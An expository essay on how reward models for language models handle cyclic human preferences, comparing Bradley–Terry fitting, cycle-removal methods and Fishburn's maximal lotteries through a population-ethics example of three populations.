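In the Luce model, the chance that a rater ranks one answer above another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. If three answers have weights 3, 2 and 1, then 60% of the rater population prefers the first to the second, 67% prefers the second to the third, and 75% prefers the first to the third. A reward model can represent these preferences perfectly. Cycles arise only because a small panel's majority sometimes differs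 from the population's. For a fixed set of answers with different weights, cycles disappear as the panel grows. In the simpler model with random rankings, the population is evenly split on every pair, so a panel's majorities are due to chance.

The probability results therefore show that a small panel is almost certain to produce a cycle if it votes on enough answers of similar quality. They don't show that a scalar reward can't represent the preferences of a whole population. That would require a cycle in the population's own majority preferences, which occurs when the population is divided equally among the three rankings in Condorcet's example.

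The assumption that raters draw their rankings independently from the same simple distribution also leaves out any structure in their disagreements. If raters differ only in their ideal answer length, and each prefers answers closer to her ideal, an odd number of them can never produce a majority cycle. This follows from a result the economist Duncan Black published in 1948.

Liu and colleagues defend the use of very large sets of answers by pointing out that a language model can generate any number of them, but they acknowledge that raters usually rank only a few. For three answers, they simulated all the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings, and about 6% of them produced a cycle. They consider this a substantial share, though about 94% produced no cycle.

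A cycle among poor answers may do no harm, so the chance of a Condorcet winner matters more. Under the same models, this chance also falls to zero as the number of answers grows. With three raters, it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers make a Condorcet winner about half as likely.

### Cycles within a rater, across raters and across criteria

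A Condorcet cycle across raters in preference data is no evidence that "better than" is cyclic, so it does not support Temkin and Rachels. The majorities of the three raters described earlier form a cycle over Small, Mixed and Large, but each rater's own ranking is transitive. All three could agree with Broome that "better than" is transitive by definition, and none of them believes what the majorities jointly imply. Whichever rater is right about the populations, "better than" is transitive.

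The philosophers' claim is instead about one person who considers all three pairs and judges in a circle. Liu and colleagues exclude this case from their probability results by assuming that every rater has a ranking. They argue that if one person's preferences could be cyclic, a system couldn't align even with that person, let alone with a group. This may be a reasonable simplification, but it assumes what Temkin and Rachels deny. Liu and colleagues' theorem about scores doesn't need this assumption, because it starts from majority preferences, however they arose. It therefore applies to the invented rates in the opening section, which raters with transitive rankings could not have produced.

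Even a cycle in one rater's comparisons is first of all evidence about her judgment. She may have been careless or used the shortcut that Voorhoeve describes, ignoring whichever difference seemed small. The cycle would support Temkin and Rachels only if she stood by all three comparisons after reflecting on them and had good reasons for each.

Cycles can also arise when different pairs are compared on different criteria. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes how to construct such cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings. The researchers chose three answers and three of the rating dimensions so that A beat B on one dimension, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. For each pair, they labelled the winner on that dimension as the preferred answer. These labels form a cycle even though the ratings on each dimension are transitive. In the same way, Ann can be taller than Ben, Ben older than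 Carl, and Carl richer than Ann.

This partly resembles Temkin's essentially comparative view, on which the factors that matter can change from one comparison to the next. But Temkin thinks there are moral reasons for the change, while the researchers chose the dimension for each pair to get a cycle. If raters were free to choose their own criteria, one rater's preferences could form a cycle as she changed criteria between comparisons. That cycle would support Temkin only if each criterion were the right one for judging which option was better overall in the comparison where she used it.

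Preference data can also fail to reflect which population raters think is better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that raters in RLHF mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they prefer all things considered. A rater may prefer an answer that recommends Large because the answer is clearer or explains its assumptions, and still think that Small is the better population. So her preferences among the three answers could form a cycle even if her views about the populations did not.

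We often can't tell from pooled preference rates which kind of cycle we are looking at. If the three majority shares in a cycle sum to no more than 200%, some mixture of raters with transitive rankings would produce exactly those rates. The cycle may then come from disagreement between raters, or from individual raters whose own judgments were cyclic. To find out which, we need to know who made each judgment, and some raters must have judged all three pairs.

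### Adding up benefits and pooling raters

In population ethics, one way to avoid the cycle is to limit aggregation, the adding up of benefits to different people. In reward learning, developers combine the judgments of many people, which is a different operation, so the same solution may not carry over.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral from social aggregation. Moral aggregation combines the considerations for and against an option, as in trading off benefits to some people against losses to others. Social aggregation combines different people's judgments, as pooling does.

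Their example is a system that must decide whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Protecting children is a reason to censor it. Its historical importance and its place in the public domain are reasons to leave it up. If the system counts reasons, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If any serious objection rules an option out, both options are impermissible. Even a person deciding alone would have to settle this question of moral combination. Asking a thousand users to vote adds a question of social combination, and each user still has to weigh the considerations before voting.

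Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers can't avoid the moral question by leaving it to the raters, because someone still has to decide whose judgments to collect, how to weigh them, and how to combine them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about contractors who aren't representative of the public. A reward model trained on their pooled labels leads the language model to optimise the result of an unstated pooling rule, which may differ from what society prefers.

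The instruction to "give up aggregation" therefore has several possible counterparts in reward learning, with different effects.

- **The raters limit aggregation.** Each rater who does so prefers Mixed to Large, and her own ranking can be transitive. But if only some raters do this, the majorities may still form a cycle. One of the three raters in the Condorcet example already limits aggregation, and the cycle arises anyway.
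- **The developers change the pooling rule.** They could stop a large number of mild preferences from outvoting a few strong ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, for instance, that copyright holders might have a veto over a system that reproduces their work, and that the people most affected by a harm might have more say about it. This protects some raters from the others, but it doesn't determine how anyone weighs small benefits against large ones. If the developers gave all the weight to the rater who accepts the total principle, the pooled ranking would put Large first.
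- **The developers stop pooling.** They could train a separate reward model for each user. Majority cycles across users would then no longer affect any one model, but each model would still have to contradict one of the three verdicts.

Pooling comes closest to adding up benefits when the raters are the people affected and each reports how good an outcome would be for her. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about this case, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. Suppose that the system and every person satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

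$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

If each person's utility is her own welfare and the weights are equal, the system ranks outcomes by total welfare, so pooling these reports is the same calculation as adding up benefits. But the formula requires a fixed list of people. It can compare Mixed with Large, which have the same 10,000 members, but it doesn't specify what value to enter for the 9,900 people who would not exist in Small.

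A majority vote wouldn't add up benefits even if everyone voted in her own interest. In a vote between Mixed and Large, 9,900 people would choose Large because they gain a point there, and a hundred would choose Mixed. The result would be the same if the 9,900 gained only a hundredth of a point each, although their gains would then total 99 points, against losses of 8,900.

The impossibility theorems for the two operations also differ. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair only by how individuals rank that pair, and not let one person decide everything. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this theorem to RLHF. It also applies Amartya Sen's theorem that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict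 with giving even two people the final say over a personal matter of their own. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) generalises Arrow's theorem and identifies a cyclic structure as the precise source of the impossibility.

Arrhenius's theorems also involve cycles, but they don't involve voters. If a developer trains a reward model on a single rater with a transitive ranking, or on a million raters who share one, Arrow's problem disappears because the model can adopt that ranking. The ranking still violates one of Arrhenius's conditions. Eckersley thought that AI systems might escape Arrow's theorem, for example by comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which the rules covered by Arrow's theorem cannot do. Better information about preference strength wouldn't remove the conflict among Small, Mixed and Large, where we already know everyone's welfare exactly.

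## One score for every answer: fitting through cycles or removing them

A scalar reward model has to contradict at least one of the three verdicts about Small, Mixed and Large. Many engineers accept this because they think a transitive ranking is the right target for training and a cycle in the data is a mistake. They can either average out the cycle while fitting the scores or remove it beforehand. The two methods can produce different rankings.

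### The case for a single score

The main argument is that noise cancels out. Suppose three answers have a true order, and each comparison is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. One comparison per pair then produces a cycle 21% of the time. If eleven raters judge each pair and the majority decides, the figure falls to about 7%, and with 101 raters cycles almost vanish. A model that can represent cycles might learn the raters' errors as if they were preferences, which a scalar model can't do.

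A single score is also easy to use. To rank 16 answers, a scalar model needs 16 scores, while a model that compares pairs may need 120 comparisons. A set of scores also has a highest value, so the language model always has a definite target.

Scalar models also perform well. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a series of reward models using only the Bradley–Terry penalty. They gathered 40 million pairs of answers, mostly written by language models, and trained on the 26 million that passed their checks. Their model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 points on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. It also agreed with people's judgments on 81% of a separate set of comparisons, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

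The Skywork researchers don't assume preferences are transitive. They expect cycles among near ties, on subjective questions with several defensible answers, and where groups of raters disagree. They call the Bradley–Terry model a "smooth surrogate" for partly cyclic data, and say they chose it mainly for "comparability and simplicity". They add that one could use the same data to train a model that represents cycles.

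Their checks also remove many contradictions before the final training. The researchers first trained a "gold" reward model on labels that people had verified. In the largest stage of filtering, they kept a pair if its label agreed with the gold model and with either a second reward model or a group of AI judges. The gold model gives each answer a single score, so labels that pass this filter can't form a cycle among answers to one prompt. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept. They also agreed with 92% of the researchers' reversals, which suggests that many of the conflicts were plain errors.

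These results are strongest where people mostly agree. About three-quarters of the pairs concern objective questions, and annotators could discard a pair when they couldn't tell which answer was better. The benchmarks mainly test whether a model gives a higher score to an answer already marked as better, so they hardly test how it handles a cycle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports that in early experiments that mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the reward models tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. Random errors may average out in a large dataset, but systematic disagreement can lead a model to score answers by a feature that has little to do with either side's reasons.

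### Fitting Small, Mixed and Large

No set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all the invented rates for Small, Mixed and Large. If raters compare each pair equally often, the scores with the lowest total penalty are about 0.41 for Small, −0.14 for Mixed and −0.28 for Large.

| Comparison | Raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Small over Large | 90% | 67% |
| Large over Mixed | 70% | 47% |
| Mixed over Small | 60% | 37% |

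The model's predictions match the majority's choice between Small and Large but reverse it on the other two pairs. The error is about 23 percentage points on every pair. When the penalty is at its lowest, no small change in an answer's score can reduce it, and this happens only when the answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed ones. Small wins 90% of its comparisons with Large and 40% with Mixed, while the model predicts 67% and 63%, and both add up to 130%. If the model predicts too few wins for Small against Large, it must therefore predict too many against Mixed, by the same amount. The same holds for the other two answers, so the error is the same size on all three pairs.

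The fit therefore splits the judgments into a ranking and a constant flow around the circle, and ignores the flow. That is right when the flow is noise, but here the flow is most of what the raters expressed. A model that gave every answer the same score would have an average penalty of 0.69 per comparison, and one that predicted the exact rates would have 0.54. The fitted model has 0.66, only a fifth of the possible improvement.

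Later training can turn this weak compromise into a firm preference. Suppose the three answers start out equally likely and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1. An optimally trained language model then recommends Small about 250 times as often as Mixed, even though 60% of raters prefer Mixed to Small.

### Ranking by average win rate

The fitted scores rank the answers by their average win rates. Small wins 65% of its comparisons on average, Mixed 45% and Large 40%. Voting theorists call this method the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election, it gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below her.

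*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits the link between reward models and the Borda count to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024). The link holds because a model that scores one answer above another also predicts that the first will do better against every rival, so its predicted win rates add up to more. At the best fit, these totals equal the observed ones, so the answer with the higher score must also have won more often.

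This holds exactly only if raters compare every pair equally often and the model can adjust each answer's score separately. In practice, reward models share parameters across answers, and raters compare some pairs far more often than others. Suppose raters keep the same preferences but compare Large with Mixed twice as often as the other pairs. The best fit then ranks Large above Mixed. If they instead compare Mixed with Small four times as often as the other pairs, the best fit ranks Mixed first. The people who choose which pairs to show can therefore change which answer ranks first, even when raters' preferences stay the same.

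The ranking also depends on which answers are included. Suppose a second answer recommends Large in slightly different words, and raters treat it just like the first. Adding this near-copy is enough to put the original Large answer ahead of Mixed. Mixed now loses to two answers, so its average win rate falls to 40%. The original Large answer rises to 43%, because it ties with its near-copy and beats Mixed.

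The Borda count can also overrule a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of raters prefer x to y, 60% prefer x to z, and 95% prefer y to z. The Condorcet winner is x, but the fit ranks y first because y beats z by so much that its average win rate is 67.5%, compared with 60% for x. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that reweighting the comparisons can make the fit follow the majorities whenever they form a consistent ranking. In this example, counting each comparison of x and y twice is enough to put x first.

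Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the ordinary fit already follows the majorities if a single rater labels each pair. Each answer then wins either all or none of its comparisons with a given rival, so its average win rate is the share of rivals it beats. If the labels contain no cycle, the best answer beats every rival, the next beats all but one, and so on. Ranking by average win rate therefore gives the same order as the labels. But one rater's label may not match what most raters would choose. Using a single rater per pair also doesn't resolve a cycle. If the three labels on Small, Mixed and Large followed the three majorities, each answer would win once, and the fit would give all three the same score.

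### The cost of a cycle

To measure how far a set of judgments is from fitting any scores, we can add up the log-odds around a circle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that raters choose one answer over another equal the difference between the two scores. If we go from Small to Large, on to Mixed and back to Small, the differences must cancel and leave zero. With the invented rates they leave

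$$\ln\frac{90}{10} + \ln\frac{70}{30} + \ln\frac{60}{40} = \ln 31.5 \approx 3.45.$$

This total is the cycle sum. If it isn't zero, no Bradley–Terry scores can fit the rates exactly, but the majorities don't have to form a cycle. The rates for x, y and z in the last example have a cycle sum of about 2.94, although the majorities rank x first, y second and z third.

Jing Dong, Yaoliang Yu and Pascal Poupart, who wrote *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the cycle sum to study what happens when a reward model becomes better at telling answers apart. A reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes the score from that list. Two answers with the same embedding must get the same score. Write p for the share of raters who choose the first answer of a pair, p̃ for the average of that share over all pairs that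 look the same to the model, and q for the model's prediction. The excess loss is the penalty beyond what a model would have if it knew every p, and it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, q)]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, and the agreement cost comes from fitting a single set of scores to the answers the model can distinguish. The following split for Small, Mixed and Large uses the best scores in each case and averages over the three pairs.

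| What the model can tell apart | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.157 | 0 | 0.157 |
| Small from the other two | 0.126 | 0 | 0.126 |
| All three | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A model that represents little more than average welfare might not distinguish Mixed, at 1.9, from Large, at 2. It would then lose no agreement to a cycle, because two groups of answers can't form one. Once the model can distinguish all three, the embedding loss disappears, but the cycle causes a loss of agreement that is almost as large.

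Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the agreement cost. If C is the cycle sum of three answers drawn at random, and κ is the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among their three pairs, then

$$\text{agreement cost} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{18}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,\kappa\, C^2\,].$$

Larger and more frequent cycle sums therefore guarantee a worse fit. The factor κ gives less weight to groups that contain a very one-sided comparison, such as the 90% for Small over Large, where κ is 0.09. A second version of the bound counts only cycles in which every majority exceeds 50% by a chosen margin.

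The bound applies only to models whose prediction for each pair is no more lopsided than the judgments, in either direction. The researchers call this a mild condition, but the best fit to the running example violates it. Raters split 60 to 40 between Mixed and Small, so the condition allows the two scores to differ by at most 0.41, but in the fit Small's score is higher by 0.55. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the scores that ordinary training would produce here, though the exact split into two parts does cover them.

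Dong and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data and on three sets of human judgments, which were ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi), and judgments of conversations with chatbots (MT-Bench). They embedded the items with pretrained language encoders and varied the number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in every dataset. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number, and they conclude that richer embeddings can make a reward model worse.

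That conclusion doesn't follow from the theory. A model with more features can ignore the extra ones and give the same scores as before, so its best possible total can't be higher. In the table above, the total falls at every step, though only slightly at the last. If extra features only separate answers that used to look alike, as the theory assumes, a rising total must come from how the researchers obtained the scores. In their tests of direct preference optimisation, for instance, they kept the trained model fixed and averaged its scores within each group instead of looking for the best scores. Richer embeddings may still cause other problems, such as overfitting, but they don't create the conflict between Mixed and Large, which is in the data even when a model can't distinguish the two and so can't represent it.

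The growing loss of agreement isn't evidence of cycles in these datasets either. Everyone in the Sushi data gave a ranking, so each person's preferences were transitive. Pooling different rankings can produce a nonzero cycle sum even when the majority preferences form an order.

### Removing cycles before training

Another approach is to remove the cycles first and then rank the answers. We can draw each answer as a point and each majority as an arrow from the winner to the loser, weighted by the margin of victory. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. The usual aim is to find the feedback arc set with the smallest total weight, which is equivalent to finding the ranking that overrules the smallest total margin. In the running example, the margins are 80 points for Small over Large, 40 for Large over Mixed, and 20 for Mixed over Small.

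| Order | Majorities overruled | Total margin |
|---|---|---|
| Small, Large, Mixed | Mixed over Small | 20 |
| Mixed, Small, Large | Large over Mixed | 40 |
| Small, Mixed, Large | Mixed over Small, Large over Mixed | 60 |
| Large, Mixed, Small | Small over Large | 80 |
| Large, Small, Mixed | Small over Large, Mixed over Small | 100 |
| Mixed, Large, Small | Large over Mixed, Small over Large | 120 |

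The best repair deletes the weakest arrow and gives the order Small, Large, Mixed. The Bradley–Terry fit gives Small, Mixed, Large, which is only third on this list. They differ because the fit uses average win rates, and Large's heavy loss to Small greatly lowers its average. The repair places Large below Small, then orders Large and Mixed only by which of them beats the other.

When we delete an arrow, the remaining arrows still determine the order of that pair. The ordinary fit predicts that 63% of raters will choose Small over Mixed. If we delete the data comparing those two and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the two remaining comparisons, the model becomes much more confident and predicts 95%.

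Finding the best set of arrows to delete is easy with three answers, but the number of possible orders grows so fast that no efficient exact method is known for large sets. Researchers therefore use a shortcut that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It puts unbeaten answers at the front of the order and answers that beat nothing at the back. When neither kind is left, it moves the answer with the largest surplus of wins over losses to the front, then repeats these steps with the rest. Finally, it deletes every arrow that points backwards. With the weights above, Small goes first because it has the largest surplus, 60. Large goes next because it beats Mixed, and this is the best order.

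*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to judgments by AI models. When GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, its judgments contained a cycle for 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems. The paper's procedure, GED, adds up the arrows from several evaluators, removes cycles with the shortcut, and ranks each answer by how many others it beats directly or through a chain.

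They also prove that the method recovers the true preferences if enough evaluators take part. The proof assumes that the true preferences contain no cycles and that each evaluator reverses each preference independently with a probability below one half. The chance of failure then shrinks exponentially as evaluators are added. But if the truth is a complete order of ten answers and evaluators err 30% of the time, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of success only with about 375 or more evaluators, and the main experiments combined three. The true chance of success may be far higher than the guarantee, but the proof assumes independent errors, and different language models often make the same mistakes.

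In one experiment, a large model wrote ten answers to each question on five benchmarks, and three small models chose among them. The selected answers scored 53.7 on average with a simple majority vote, 54.9 when the researchers combined the judgments without removing cycles, and 56.1 with GED, which removes them. The theorem assumes that the answers have a true order. This is reasonable for several of these benchmarks, whose questions have correct answers, but much less reasonable for a question about which future a planner should aim for.

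Other researchers clean the training data instead of choosing an answer. In *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an AI evaluator judges each pair twice, with the answers' positions swapped. If the verdict changes, the pair counts as a tie and gets arrows in both directions. *ELSPR* then finds strongly connected components, which are groups of answers where the arrows lead from any member to any other. Within each component, it ranks the answers by number of wins, treats equal numbers as a tie, and keeps only the judgments that agree with this ranking. Small, Mixed and Large would each have one win, so they would tie, and all three judgments would be dropped because none of them is a tie.

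The researchers used a large model to judge answers from 14 language models, then trained smaller evaluators on either the original judgments or a cleaned set containing about 80% of them. They measured inconsistency as the share of answers that lie in a component of at least three answers that don't all tie. This share averaged 64% for evaluators trained on the original data and 50% for those trained on the cleaned data. Deleting a random fifth of the data instead had little effect, so the improvement came from which judgments they removed.

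However, this measure counts more than cycles. If A beats B and both tie with C, the three form a component, because ties can be followed in either direction. Near ties of this kind are common and need not be contradictory. Agreement with human judges also rose by only 0.6 points, from 66.5% to 67.1%. An evaluator that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so an evaluator can become much more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

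*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes cycles while the language model is learning. For each question, the model writes several answers and an AI judge compares every pair. The shortcut deletes the arrows that point backwards, and each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Cycles appeared in 5% to 9% of sets of four answers, depending on the judge.

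They defend this method by arguing that a mistaken arrow tends to lie on many cycles. Suppose a judge ranks the worst of eight answers above the best, and is right about any other pair 80% of the time. Each of the six answers in between completes a cycle if the judge correctly places it below the best and above the worst, which happens 64% of the time. We should therefore expect about four cycles through the mistaken arrow. Correct arrows usually lie on fewer, so cycles help the method identify mistaken arrows when there are many answers and few mistakes.

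It gives none for a cycle of three, where every arrow lies on exactly one cycle. The arrows in this method also have no weights, so the 90% majority for Small counts no more than the 60% majority for Mixed. Each answer has one win and one loss, so the shortcut has to break the tie arbitrarily. If it puts Small first, Small gets a reward of 1, Large 0 and Mixed −1. These differences come only from the arbitrary tie-break, whereas plain win rates would have rewarded all three equally.

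The method brought modest benefits in the experiments. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 52.9, against 51.6 both with plain win rates and when the researchers broke cycles at random. HodgeRank, which fits scores to the comparisons by least squares and so averages over cycles much as a Bradley–Terry fit does, scored 52.5. Each figure varied by about a point between runs, so the results don't show that removing cycles is better than averaging over them.

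*Voting with the Graph* also gives a reason not to aim for a low rate of cycles. Of four ways of instructing the judge, the one that produced the fewest cycles (2.3%) was the least accurate (77%), and the one that produced the most (6.7%) was the most accurate (86%). Cautious instructions led the judge to call more ties, and a tie produces no arrow that could be part of a cycle.

### What each repair gives up

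Each arrow represents one of Arrhenius's conditions: Quality for Small over Large, Non-Anti Egalitarianism for Large over Mixed, and Dominance Addition for Mixed over Small. A procedure that overrules an arrow therefore violates a principle of population ethics, whether or not anyone intended it.

| Method | Result | Condition rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit, equal comparisons | Small, Mixed, Large | Dominance Addition and Non-Anti Egalitarianism |
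| Deleting the weakest arrow, as in GED | Small, Large, Mixed | Dominance Addition |
| Ties within a component, as in ELSPR | Three-way tie | All three |
| Unweighted removal, as in *Voting with the Graph* | Depends on how the tie is broken | Any one of the three |

The fit is the hardest of these to defend as an ethical view. It requires rejecting two conditions when rejecting one would be enough. Its order also matches none of the three raters' rankings in the opening section, because averaging people's judgments can produce a ranking that nobody holds.

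Deleting the weakest arrow gives the same order as the average principle, and Dominance Addition is arguably the most doubtful of the three conditions. But the method drops it only because its majority is the smallest. Suppose support for Large over Mixed fell from 70% to 55%, with the other rates unchanged. That arrow would now be the weakest, and deleting it would give the order Mixed, Small, Large. This order violates Non-Anti Egalitarianism instead and matches the view of those who limit aggregation. The order would have changed because fewer raters preferred Large to Mixed, even though the arguments about equality and about adding lives worth living stayed the same.

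The three-way tie in ELSPR isn't neutral if we read it as a ranking, because it implies that Small is no better than Large, which almost everyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion denies. If we read it only as a decision to drop the three judgments from the training data, it implies nothing about the populations. The trained model will still score one above another, and which one scores higher will depend on what the model learned from other comparisons.

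## Keeping the cycle: models of pairs and randomised choice

Any single ranking of Small, Mixed and Large contradicts at least one majority preference, which is a loss if all three reflect what people want. Fishburn (1991), in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, writes that many economists treat transitivity as the cornerstone of rational choice, while others think intransitive preferences may be truths that people reach by careful comparison. LaValle and Fishburn (1988), in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, take the second view. They argue that intelligent people and groups have good reasons for cyclic preferences in too many settings for a theory of rational choice to exclude such preferences.

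A theory that allows cyclic preferences needs a way to describe them without giving each option its own score. It also needs a way to choose when every option loses to some other option. The usual proposal is to choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the preferences.

### A utility for pairs

In expected utility theory, each outcome has a number, its utility, and a lottery is worth the average utility of its outcomes. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, replaces this with a function φ that takes two lotteries at a time. Lottery p is better than q exactly when φ(p, q) is positive. The function is skew-symmetric, which means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), and it is bilinear, which means that we compare two lotteries by averaging over every pair of outcomes they could produce:

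$$\varphi(p,q) = \sum_x \sum_y p(x)\,q(y)\,\varphi(x,y).$$

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) is the difference between two utilities, u(x) − u(y). These differences cannot form a cycle, for the same reason that Bradley–Terry scores cannot. In general, though, φ can take any value for each pair of outcomes, so it can be positive for Small over Large, Large over Mixed and Mixed over Small.

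Fishburn proved that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy three axioms. Continuity requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mix of p and r is exactly as good as q. Convexity requires that a lottery better than both q and r is also better than every mix of them, with similar rules for "worse than" and "as good as". Symmetry applies when q is exactly as good as an even mix of p and r, and requires that certain ties still hold when p and r are swapped. The axioms fix φ up to multiplication by a positive number.

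None of them requires transitivity. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) notes that the theory also does without the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that if p is better than q, then a coin toss between p and r is better than a coin toss between q and r. Many people violate independence in experiments, which was a large part of Fishburn's motivation.

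Fishburn also thought that some cycles are too regular to be careless mistakes. He cites a 1954 study in which Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students made choices that formed a cycle, and all seventeen cycles ran in the same direction. Random choices would have produced about as many cycles in each direction. The students seem to have picked whichever partner was ahead on two of the three qualities, the same rule that produced a cycle among Muñoz's three philosophers.

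### Why some lottery is always unbeaten

Fishburn replies that the money pump argument reflects a lack of imagination about how to choose from a cycle. When each option loses to another, no single option is a sensible choice, but a person can also consider lotteries over the options. He credits Germain Kreweras with showing in 1961 that one of these lotteries can be at least as good as everything else. Voting theorists call such a lottery a maximal lottery.

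The guarantee that one exists comes from John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Suppose that a planner and an opponent each choose a lottery over the same finite set of options, and the planner gains φ(p, q). Having to announce her lottery first looks like a disadvantage, because the opponent can pick the best reply to it. Von Neumann proved that it costs her nothing:

$$\max_p \min_q \varphi(p,q) \;=\; \min_q \max_p \varphi(p,q).$$

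The right-hand side is what she can secure if the opponent goes first. It can't be less than zero, because she could copy the opponent's lottery and tie. The left-hand side therefore can't be less than zero either, so she could announce a lottery in advance that no option or other lottery would beat.

In Fishburn's formula for three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the running example, the three margins add up to 140.

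| Option | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 80 | 4/7 |
| Small | 40 | 2/7 |
| Large | 20 | 1/7 |

To check that nothing beats this lottery, we can average each option's margins against it:

- **Small** loses to Mixed by 20 and beats Large by 80, so its average margin is (4/7)(−20) + (1/7)(80) = 0.
- **Mixed** beats Small by 20 and loses to Large by 40, so its average margin is (2/7)(20) + (1/7)(−40) = 0.
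- **Large** loses to Small by 80 and beats Mixed by 40, so its average margin is (2/7)(−80) + (4/7)(40) = 0.

Each option ties with the lottery, and so does any mix of them.

Mixed is the most likely result, even though Small has the largest majority and the highest average win rate, because Mixed is the only option that beats Small. A lottery with less of Mixed would lose to Small. Extra support for an option can also make it less likely to be chosen. If everyone preferred Small to Large, instead of 90%, Small's probability would fall from 29% to 25%, because the lottery would need more of Mixed to offset Small's bigger win over Large.

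Unlike fitting scores, this method uses only the preference rates, so showing one pair more often than another makes no difference once the rates are known. Near-copies don't distort it either. In the Bradley–Terry fit, adding a second answer that recommended Large was enough to lift the original above Mixed. In a maximal lottery, the two copies of Large would split its 1/7 between them and the other probabilities would stay the same. Voting theorists call this property composition-consistency. Another property, population-consistency, requires that if two groups of voters would each choose a certain lottery, the combined group would choose it too. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that only maximal lotteries satisfy both conditions.

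Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, reach the same rule through Arrow's theorem. They let the group's preferences cover all lotteries over the options and don't require those preferences to be transitive. They assume only continuity, convexity and a mild symmetry condition, much as Fishburn does. They prove that, if people may rank the options in any order, a rule can meet Arrow's conditions and treat all voters equally only if each person compares two lotteries by which is more likely to give the result she prefers. Exactly one such rule exists, and it compares lotteries by their average majority margins.

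In their main illustration, a hundred delegates must choose among four budgets. Budget A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The mix that no budget beats is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C, with none of the fourth budget. Since money is divisible, the delegates can adopt this mix as a budget, which gives 25% to education, 30% to health and the rest to transport and defence. A planner choosing among populations can't combine them this way. She can only draw one at random, so she still ends up with a single population that loses to another.

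### Models that can learn a cycle

To use any of this with language models, engineers need a model that can predict cyclic preferences among answers nobody has compared. The obvious design takes both answers as input and predicts which one people will choose, but its prediction can change when the answers swap places, and it has to process every pair separately.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model, which reads each answer once and gives it a short list of numbers. In the simplest version the list has two numbers, (a, b). The score for answer x over answer y is

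$$s(x \text{ over } y) = a_x b_y - b_x a_y,$$

and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns it into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of the score, so the order of presentation makes no difference. This is the same skew-symmetry that Fishburn requires of φ.

Two numbers per answer are enough to reproduce all the invented rates for Small, Mixed and Large.

| Answer | a | b |
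|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0 |
| Large | 0 | 2.197 |
| Mixed | −0.386 | −0.405 |

For Small over Large the score is 1 × 2.197 − 0 × 0 = 2.197, which gives 90%. For Large over Mixed it is about 0.85, which gives 70%, and for Mixed over Small it is 0.405, which gives 60%.

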